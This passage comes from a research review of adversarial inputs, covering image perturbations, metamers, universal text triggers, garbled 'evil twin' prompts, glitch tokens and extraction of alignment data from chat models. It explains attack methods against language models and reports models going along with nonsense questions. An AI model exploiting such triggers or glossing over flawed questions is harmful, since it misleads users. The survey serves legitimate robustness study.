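| Patterns, AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
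| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

### How strong is the agreement?

Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who scored above chance, which makes the agreement look much stronger than the mean does. With 48 images and 48 labels, a guesser gets one match on average, so two matches put a person above chance. They also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues point out that blindfolded people would do quite well on this measure. About 26% would get two or more matches by luck and 37% exactly one, for a score of about 45%. Of the 335 real participants in the two experiments with 48 labels, none agreed with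 AlexNet on as many as half of the images.

Mean agreement also depends on how many labels people choose from. Suppose a person's sense of how well a label fits an image follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0.91 higher for AlexNet's label than for the others. Someone who always picks the best fit would then agree with AlexNet 74% of the time with two labels, 52% with four and 12% with 48. The measured figures are 74%, 50% (from a later experiment on ten of the images) and 10%. The 74% and the 10% are therefore consistent with the same weak preference.

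The preference also varied from image to image. Most people agreed with AlexNet about the image labelled "chainlink fence", which looks like a chain-link fence, but agreement was at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own, with 200 people in each. The first offered four labels for each of ten pattern images. For an image of a bright orange curve that the network classifies as a volcano, the choices were "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking alternatives that shared a visible feature with the image. People chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the three alternatives were random. This shows that people noticed the orange curve but found little to mark it as a volcano, whereas the network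 was over 99% confident with all 1,000 classes available.

The choice of image affected agreement as much as the choice of labels did. The 2014 experiment had produced several images per class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked a separate group which looked most and least like the class. Agreement was well above chance for the most typical images and below chance for the least typical, though the network was equally confident about both. Agreement was at chance for the static images made to fool an MNIST network, and for new static images that the researchers made by following the gradients of two ImageNet networks. None of the new images did significantly better than chance.

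In the last experiment, at least nine out of ten networks gave each image the same label. People still chose that label less than 25% of the time when the three alternatives shared features with the image. But one of the researchers first removed images that plainly showed their class, so the result probably understates how often people agree with the networks on transferable images in general.

The experiments still support a weaker version of the original claim, that people can often use colours, curves and textures in a fooling image to rule out some labels. Networks evidently use some of the same features. The experiments don't show that people recognise the object, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that most participants did. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, and note that a classifier's output can't represent that difference.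 This reasonably explains why a network gives a fooling image some label, but not why its confidence is 99% when people spread their answers over many labels.

### Ratings that can all be zero

In a forced-choice test, a correct answer can be a lucky guess, so Borji included a "cannot tell" button in his five-person pilot. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided the problem by asking 90 people to rate how likely it was that each of ten classes was present in a picture, and letting them give every class zero.

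The pictures were synthetic inputs on which two networks, A and B, disagreed. To make one, Golan and colleagues started from noise and used gradient ascent to raise

$$\min\{\,p_A(3),\; 1 - p_A(7),\; p_B(7),\; 1 - p_B(3)\,\}$$

where $p_A(3)$ is the probability A gives to the picture containing a 3. The score is high only if A detects a 3 and no 7, while B detects a 7 and no 3. People can't agree with both networks, so their ratings always count against at least one of them.

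When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the pictures usually looked meaningless. When one was ABS, the model with a separate generator for each digit, the pictures almost always showed a recognisable digit of the class that ABS detected. Across all the digit pictures, including ordinary ones, ABS predicted people's ratings best. JEM, the classifier that also models the data, did best on CIFAR-10, although on the synthetic pictures alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

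These results make it unlikely that the forced choice explains all the agreement between people and networks. People share features with some classifiers, but how much they share depends on how the classifier was trained. On ordinary handwritten digits, the standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than ABS did, so a test using only those digits would not have revealed the difference.

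*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) used a related method to study differences between people. It generated images near the boundaries between a network's classes and found that variation in people's answers was correlated with their response times.

### Small perturbations at a glance

People still recognise the original object after a small perturbation, so researchers look for weaker effects on their answers. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, then flashed random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

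Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, so that it would be more likely to fool people too. They also put a layer in front of the networks that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. People could see a change of that size, but it generally didn't alter what they thought the picture showed if they had time to look.

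People might make more mistakes simply because the perturbation spoils the picture, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned it upside down before adding it. The flipped perturbation had the same amount and texture of noise but no longer lined up with the photograph, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) puts the difference in this experiment at 4 to 9 percentage points.

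Another control used pictures that belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose. In a session about cats and dogs, for example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" by up to 40 levels. They chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups of classes that Elsayed and colleagues tested, a result that a general loss of picture quality can't explain.

When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They accept that the upright perturbation may have covered details that people needed. This may explain part of the rise in errors.

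Elsayed and colleagues showed people the images only briefly, partly because this leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, which most image networks lack. If that feedback were the main difference between people and networks, brief viewing should make their mistakes more alike. But Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, studied which individual images are difficult for people and for networks, and trace the differences to early processing rather than late feedback.

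### Smaller perturbations and unlimited time

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. People had no time limit, and the perturbations were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels.

The most tightly controlled version showed 389 people two copies of a photograph. The attack had moved one copy towards a class such as "cat" and the other towards a class such as "truck", while the photograph showed something else, perhaps an omelette. In some blocks of trials people chose which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who always preferred the sharper copy would pick the same one for both questions and score 50% overall.

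With changes of only 2 levels, people chose the copy that matched the attack 52% of the time. A network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. Averaged over all four sizes, people chose it 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect was reliable for every pair of classes and grew with the size of the perturbation.

Forced choice can reveal an influence too weak to change what people think a picture shows. Even with perturbations of 16 levels, people made few mistakes when asked to name the object. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but it doesn't show that these perturbations fool people in ordinary viewing.

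The shared patterns may consist partly of edges. In a direct comparison, people found perturbations made with transformers more like the target class than those made with convolutional networks. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for an image was weakly correlated with how many more edges its perturbation had.

### When people change their answer too

Perturbations from adversarially trained networks affect people much more. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) limited changes to an L2 norm of 30, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart on that scale, and random noise of size 30 doesn't stop people recognising objects. People saw each altered picture for 200 milliseconds and chose which of nine kinds of animal it showed.

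Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people's choices. Perturbations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 led people to choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference to how often people failed to choose the original animal.

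The size of the change alone doesn't explain this. Changing every value in Veerabadran and colleagues' pictures by 16 levels gives an L2 norm of about 28, close to Gaziv and colleagues' limit, yet people could still name those pictures. Gaziv and colleagues' adversarially trained network had added visible features of another animal.

If most people see a different animal after an image is altered, a network that changes its answer is not making a mistake by their standard. This can happen within the usual limit on changes when testing defences. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) describes attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, made on a robust network that combines predictions from several of its own layers. One attack changed a picture of a house so that both the model and people overwhelmingly classified it as a road. A benchmark that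 keeps the original label counts this as a successful attack.

People can also notice an alteration without changing their answer. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants looked for signs of tampering in 50 pictures, half of them attacked. They flagged 42% of the attacked pictures when the limit was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8.

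Gaziv and colleagues also started from random noise, with the same limit of 30. People chose the target animal 70% of the time, more often than when the attack started from a photograph. But the pictures of some animals were often unconvincing, and the noise, unlike a photograph, didn't already show a different animal. People also had to choose one of nine buttons, so a vague resemblance to the target can be enough for them to pick it.

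### Metamers: matching a network's internal response

A metamer is a stimulus that differs physically from another but produces the same response in some system. For example, two mixtures of light can look like exactly the same colour. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks:

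1. Give the network a photograph and record the activity in one layer.
2. Start a new image from white noise.
3. Change its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activity in that layer.
4. Keep it only if the match is far closer than for two random photographs and the network gives both images the same class.

A metamer is a synthetic input with almost no feature distance from a real photograph in the chosen layer. Each layer's only input is the output of the previous layer, so all later layers also respond almost identically. Earlier layers may respond quite differently.

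If the network discards only differences that don't matter to people, people should recognise the metamer as easily as the photograph. Feather and colleagues tested this by asking groups of about 20 people to choose one of 16 categories for each image. Metamers for early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people recognised them. In all ten ordinary networks, people recognised fewer metamers as the layers got deeper. Many metamers for the last layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to chance, although the networks still classified them correctly.

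The same happened with networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and speech networks. People had to identify a spoken word from 793 possibilities, and metamers for the speech networks' late layers sounded like noise to them.

Like Kumano and colleagues' nearly blank images, the late-layer image metamers match a photograph's features without looking like it to people.

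Adversarial training made the models' late-layer metamers much more recognisable to people, while training with random perturbations of the same size did not. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels while making the metamers also helped, but less than adversarial training. People still recognised late-layer metamers from adversarially trained models less well than photographs. Choosing from only 16 categories also inflates the scores for badly distorted images.

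The metamers of more robust networks were not reliably more recognisable. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. Metamers from the version designed to avoid the distortions that arise when a network shrinks an image were far more recognisable than those from the version whose first layers imitated the visual cortex.

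When people couldn't recognise a metamer, other networks usually couldn't either. Across 219 layers from many networks, how well people recognised the metamers closely followed how well other networks did on average. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks respond to, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. People might have metamers of their own, but nobody can test this because making one would require detailed access to a person's brain responses.

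If the problem comes from quirks of single networks, matching several networks at once should help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching groups of convolutional networks can produce natural-looking, recognisable images. Matching groups of adversarially trained transformers produced images that looked natural but scored low on recognisability.

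This seems to conflict with Dujmović and colleagues' finding that people often rejected labels on which at least nine networks agreed. But their images only had to produce the same final label, and a few shared colours or textures may be enough. A metamer for several networks has to reproduce each one's response to a whole photograph, which makes it much less likely that people won't recognise the image.

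## Altered text and machine-built text given to language models

An attacker can change an image's pixel values by amounts too small to see, but can't change text this way. A language model receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace, add or delete a token, and a reader can see any of these changes. Even a small change can alter the meaning. For example, replacing "delightful" with "dreadful" in a film review changes the correct label from positive to negative. As with pictures, an altered text is an adversarial example only if readers would still give it the original label.

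### Distance and confidence in text

Researchers usually measure how unusual a text is by its perplexity. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, much as a PixelCNN does with pixel values. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Suppose the model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 10, as if the model had faced ten equally likely tokens at every step. If someone replaces the last token with one that has a probability of 0.000001, the perplexity rises to 100. In a text of 100 tokens, a swap that lowers one token's probability by the same factor raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 11, if the other probabilities stay the same. Perplexity is therefore good for detecting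 garbled text but can easily miss one changed word in a long document.

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the number of bits per token, so perplexity is the text version of the bits per dimension used for pictures. It has a similar limitation, because low perplexity doesn't show that a text makes sense.

Confidence can mean several things for text. When a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, its confidence is the class probability from its softmax output, as with pictures. A model that writes text assigns a probability to each possible next token, and therefore to a whole continuation. A chat model's output can also express certainty or doubt in words. This stated confidence can differ from the token probabilities, since a model may assign a very high probability to the words "I'm not sure".

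### Replacing and deleting words

HotFlip, an attack from 2018, replaces words with the help of the gradient. A network represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. If $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $L$ is the loss for the answer the attacker wants, HotFlip looks for the token whose embedding $e'$ minimises

$$(e' - e)^\top \nabla_e L$$

*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) describes how an attack that replaces tokens makes sentiment classifiers give wrong answers. The attack estimates the effect of each replacement with the same linear formula as the fast gradient sign method. This estimate is usually good for the tiny steps taken with images, but it may be wrong for text, where the attacker has to jump all the way to another token's embedding. Later attacks therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements, then run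 the model on each one.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words instead. Their method, input reduction, measures a word's importance by how much the model's confidence in its original answer falls without that word. It removes the least important word, then measures again and repeats this as long as the answer stays the same. Carter and colleagues later used a very similar method on pixels.

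One example of input reduction comes from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short paragraphs. In the example's paragraph, John Jacob Astor gives Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", and the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

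The model still had the whole paragraph, so it may have learned which phrases are likely answers whatever the question. In another example that supports this, a paragraph names the practice grounds of two American football teams, and the question is where the Broncos practised. Deleting "Broncos" makes the question unanswerable, but the model's answer and its confidence of about 0.9 hardly changed. Confidence fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when "Where" was removed.

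The shortened SQuAD questions had about two words left on average. The model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and on SNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Confidence rose on questions about pictures. The method favours high confidence because it always deletes the word whose removal lowers confidence the least. People's score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7 out of 100 when they were given the shortened questions, and they showed almost no preference between these and randomly shortened ones.

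Feng and colleagues call these inputs rubbish examples, after the rubbish class examples among images. But each one began as an ordinary question and became meaningless through alteration, like Borji's heavily altered pictures. Feng and colleagues then retrained the models to give high-entropy answers to shortened inputs, much as CEDA does with noise. When they repeated the reduction on the retrained models, the average SQuAD question kept 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and accuracy on full questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. For SNLI, the remaining length rose only from 1.5 words to 2.2.

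### One phrase that works on every input

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that change a model's answer on almost any text, the counterpart of universal perturbations for images. For a trigger $t$ and a target answer $\tilde{y}$, they minimised the average loss over many texts $x$:

$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ L(\tilde{y}, f(t; x)) \big]$$

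where $t; x$ is the text with the trigger in front. The search starts with a trigger such as "the the the", uses HotFlip's estimate to shortlist replacements for each word, and keeps those that work best on a batch of texts. Wallace and colleagues excluded words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be no surprise.

For a sentiment classifier, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these words to the start of positive film reviews lowered the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered it to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The combined text is an altered input because the original review is still readable in it.

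For SNLI, adding one word was enough to cause errors. The table shows accuracy on pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first. Wallace and colleagues searched for the words using the first two models but not the third.

| Word added to the second sentence | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

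Adding "nobody" to a sentence could arguably change its meaning, but adding "championship" does not. Wallace and colleagues found that the trigger words match known biases in SNLI, where certain words tend to accompany certain labels. This would explain why the triggers transfer to the held-out model, which was trained on the same biased data. The words resemble the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, except that people can read them.

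Triggers transferred less consistently in question answering, where the trigger contained a fixed phrase that the attack was meant to make the model give as its answer. For "who" questions, the model used to find the trigger gave that answer 48.3% of the time, and three other models gave it between 4.2% and 21.9% of the time. For "why" questions, the rate was 31.6% on the model used to find the trigger but 49.7% on one of the others.

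A filter could easily notice the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) makes this criticism and aims for more natural phrases. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) had already produced triggers that worked and looked natural to people, so a trigger doesn't have to be far from ordinary language.

### Garbled prompts that do the work of readable ones

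Melamed and colleagues looked for text that has the same effect on a model as a readable prompt $p^*$. They had the model write 100 responses $d$ to the readable prompt, then searched for the prompt $p$ that made those responses most probable. This approximately minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim P(\cdot \mid p^*)} \big[ \ln P(d \mid p^*) - \ln P(d \mid p) \big]$$

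which is zero if the two prompts lead to exactly the same distribution of responses. Nothing in this objective rewards readable text.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of 3.7. GPT-4, given the same responses, reconstructed the prompt as "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", with a divergence of 19.4. A typical response is about 40 times less probable after the garbled prompt than after the original, and over 200 million times less probable after GPT-4's prompt. The comparison favours the garbled prompt because only that prompt was optimised for this measure and because GPT-4's version left out the request for two ways.

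The search was most successful when it started from GPT-4's guess, which it then beat in 92% of cases, compared with only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. So many of the garbled prompts are closer to altered text than to text built from scratch, which may be why words like "aerate soil" often survive.

The prompts transferred well to other models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts made for the Vicuna model to 14 models, including Vicuna itself, and had GPT-4 judge whether each response answered the original request. Vicuna-7B got the top rating for 71 of them, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku for 36. Penalizing unlikely wording made the prompts more fluent but their effect less like that of the originals.

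In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) built ten-token prompts that made Pythia, a model with public training data, produce a particular sentence. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in these prompts never occur in the training data, but the pairs formed by the prompt's last token and the first token of the model's continuation are about as common as pairs in ordinary text. One prompt contains the words "parental", "depressive", "teen" and "loss", and Pythia continues it with "parents are going through a divorce".

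Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the continuation. Melamed and colleagues had found that garbled prompts depend on nearly all their tokens, more so than readable prompts do, but they used a different test. They replaced tokens with an "unknown" marker and measured any shift in the distribution of responses, which can occur without changing the most likely continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked only whether that continuation stayed the same.

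In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared perplexity with confidence. They measured confidence by output entropy, which is lower when the model is more certain of the next token. They tested two OPT models on facts such as which continent a place belongs to, using prompts written by people and prompts optimised for correct answers.

| Model and prompt | Perplexity | Output entropy | Accuracy |
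|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350m, human | 600 | 5.0 | 29.5% |
| OPT-350m, optimised | 40,900 | 4.3 | 43.4% |
| OPT-1.3b, human | 400 | 4.7 | 28.8% |
| OPT-1.3b, optimised | 30,300 | 3.9 | 46.1% |

OPT has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, and a model that assigned them all equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,265 on any text. The optimised prompts come close to that, yet the models were more confident and more often correct after them. CLIP also gave high scores to optimised noise far from the data, but noise has no correct caption, whereas the question here has a correct answer and the search favoured prompts that led the model to give it. Some of the gain may come from hints about common answers, since one optimised prompt for the continent task contains the word "Antarctica".

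### "Unnatural languages"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, instead optimised the probability that a model would translate a garbled string back into the original sentence. Their search starts with the sentence's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks, and replaces tokens to raise this probability on two small models. A sentence about someone collecting starfish becomes a string that begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do".

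Duan and colleagues asked models plain-English questions about such strings to see whether the models could use the information in them. One set of texts described invented things, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of simple arithmetic problems. The search didn't use any of the models in the table, and the average also includes two other models.

| Model | Invented facts: original / shuffled / optimised | Arithmetic: original / shuffled / optimised |
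|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% / 35% / 65% | 97% / 21% / 41% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% / 73% / 93% | 100% / 38% / 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% / 61% / 88% | 95% / 25% / 53% |
| Average of five | 98% / 54% / 80% | 88% / 27% / 54% |

The shuffled text shows how much a model can do with the original words alone. The optimised strings look worse to a person but work much better than the shuffled text, so the search must have added information that models can use to work out how the words belong together. The search still relied on the original words, since the results were much poorer when Duan and colleagues kept the original tokens out of it.

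They also trained models on 1,000 garbled requests paired with answers in normal English. On a broad set of tests, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8% after this training, compared with 76.0% after training on readable requests. It scored 62.7% when random tokens replaced the requests and 63.1% when the requests were left out. The garbled requests therefore taught the model something that the answers alone didn't. The benefit was smaller for Llama-3-8B, which scored 54.7% with garbled requests and 51.6% with none.

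### Tokens the model hardly ever saw

A single token can also be far from the training data. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model, often using a different collection of text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that some tokens therefore appear rarely or never in training, so the model has little chance to learn what they mean. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp". *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) found that such tokens caused bizarre behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including insults. Many of them also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should always produce the same one.

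Unlike fooling images, these under-trained tokens, or glitch tokens, don't usually seem to make a model confident in its predictions. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a method that searches for them by maximising the entropy, or uncertainty, of those predictions. Nobody has optimised the tokens to produce a particular answer. They remain a problem, and *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes a repair that splits text into tokens differently and leaves the model unchanged.

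### What a chat model writes when given nothing

Text made from the model alone can also be ordinary. Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-3-Instruct only the part of the template that comes before a user's message. The model continued with a plausible user request, then answered it when the researchers put it back into the template. They collected 4 million requests this way. More than half were for information, and others involved creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics.

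Magpie draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities, so the result is typical of what the model has learned to expect at that point. Optimising a prompt for its effect means searching for an extreme, with no such limit on how strange the prompt can become. Sampling from a language model is a natural way to get realistic inputs because the model, unlike an ordinary image classifier, is a model of the data.

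Xu and colleagues suspected that the model had partly memorised its training requests. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tested this on OLMo 2, whose training data are public. For each generated text, they found the most similar example in the data used to turn the base model into a chat model. They measured similarity by comparing embeddings of whole texts, with identical texts scoring 1. Similarity averaged 0.892 when the model started from the user template and 0.857 when it started only from the marker that begins any document.

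That gap is small, and the near-copies are stronger evidence. In one, the model repeated an arithmetic question, its correct answer and its explanation, changing only the wrong options. The embeddings gave this pair a similarity of 0.986, while comparing characters gave 0.699, too low to catch the match. A model trained with reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word.

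Barbero and colleagues also trained a new chat model on about 930,000 generated conversations and compared it with a model trained on the real data. The new model scored 60.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 61.2% for the other model. It did better on school mathematics (78.5% against 73.8%) but much worse on a test of following exact instructions (50.3% against 66.2%). The conversations didn't come entirely from the original model, because another model, Gemini 2.5, had filtered and processed them.

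### Whether chat models voice doubt

A fluent question can be meaningless, unlike garbled prompts, which look meaningless to people but carry meaning for a model. Arena, a website that compares AI models, describes a test of such questions by Peter Gostev called BullshitBench v2. It has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics that combine real technical terms incoherently. People wrote them to sound legitimate, so their perplexity is probably unremarkable. Three AI judges decide whether a model clearly rejects the question, raises some doubts but goes along with it, or answers as if it made sense.

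Across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the share of nonsense prompts that models clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. The best model not made by Anthropic, a Qwen model, scored 78%. The best OpenAI and Google models each scored 48%, and Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37%. The models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced many of them. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025.

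Longer reasoning didn't reliably raise scores, and it lowered them in several model families. Arena suggests that reasoning training rewards models for solving whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to build an answer rather than check the question.

The scores measure what a model writes, which may not match its internal probabilities. Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, argues that the scores mix the ability to detect nonsense with a preference for refusing bluntly, so a model that notices the problem but politely tries to help would lose points. One of the three judges was also the top-scoring model, and the judges agreed only about 80% of the time. The large gaps between models probably reflect real differences in behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about which models recognise nonsense.

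In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) gave models sensible questions with flawed source texts, and found that even leading models often failed to decline to answer when they should have. This is nearly the reverse of Feng and colleagues' experiment, which paired an intact paragraph with a question that had lost its meaning.
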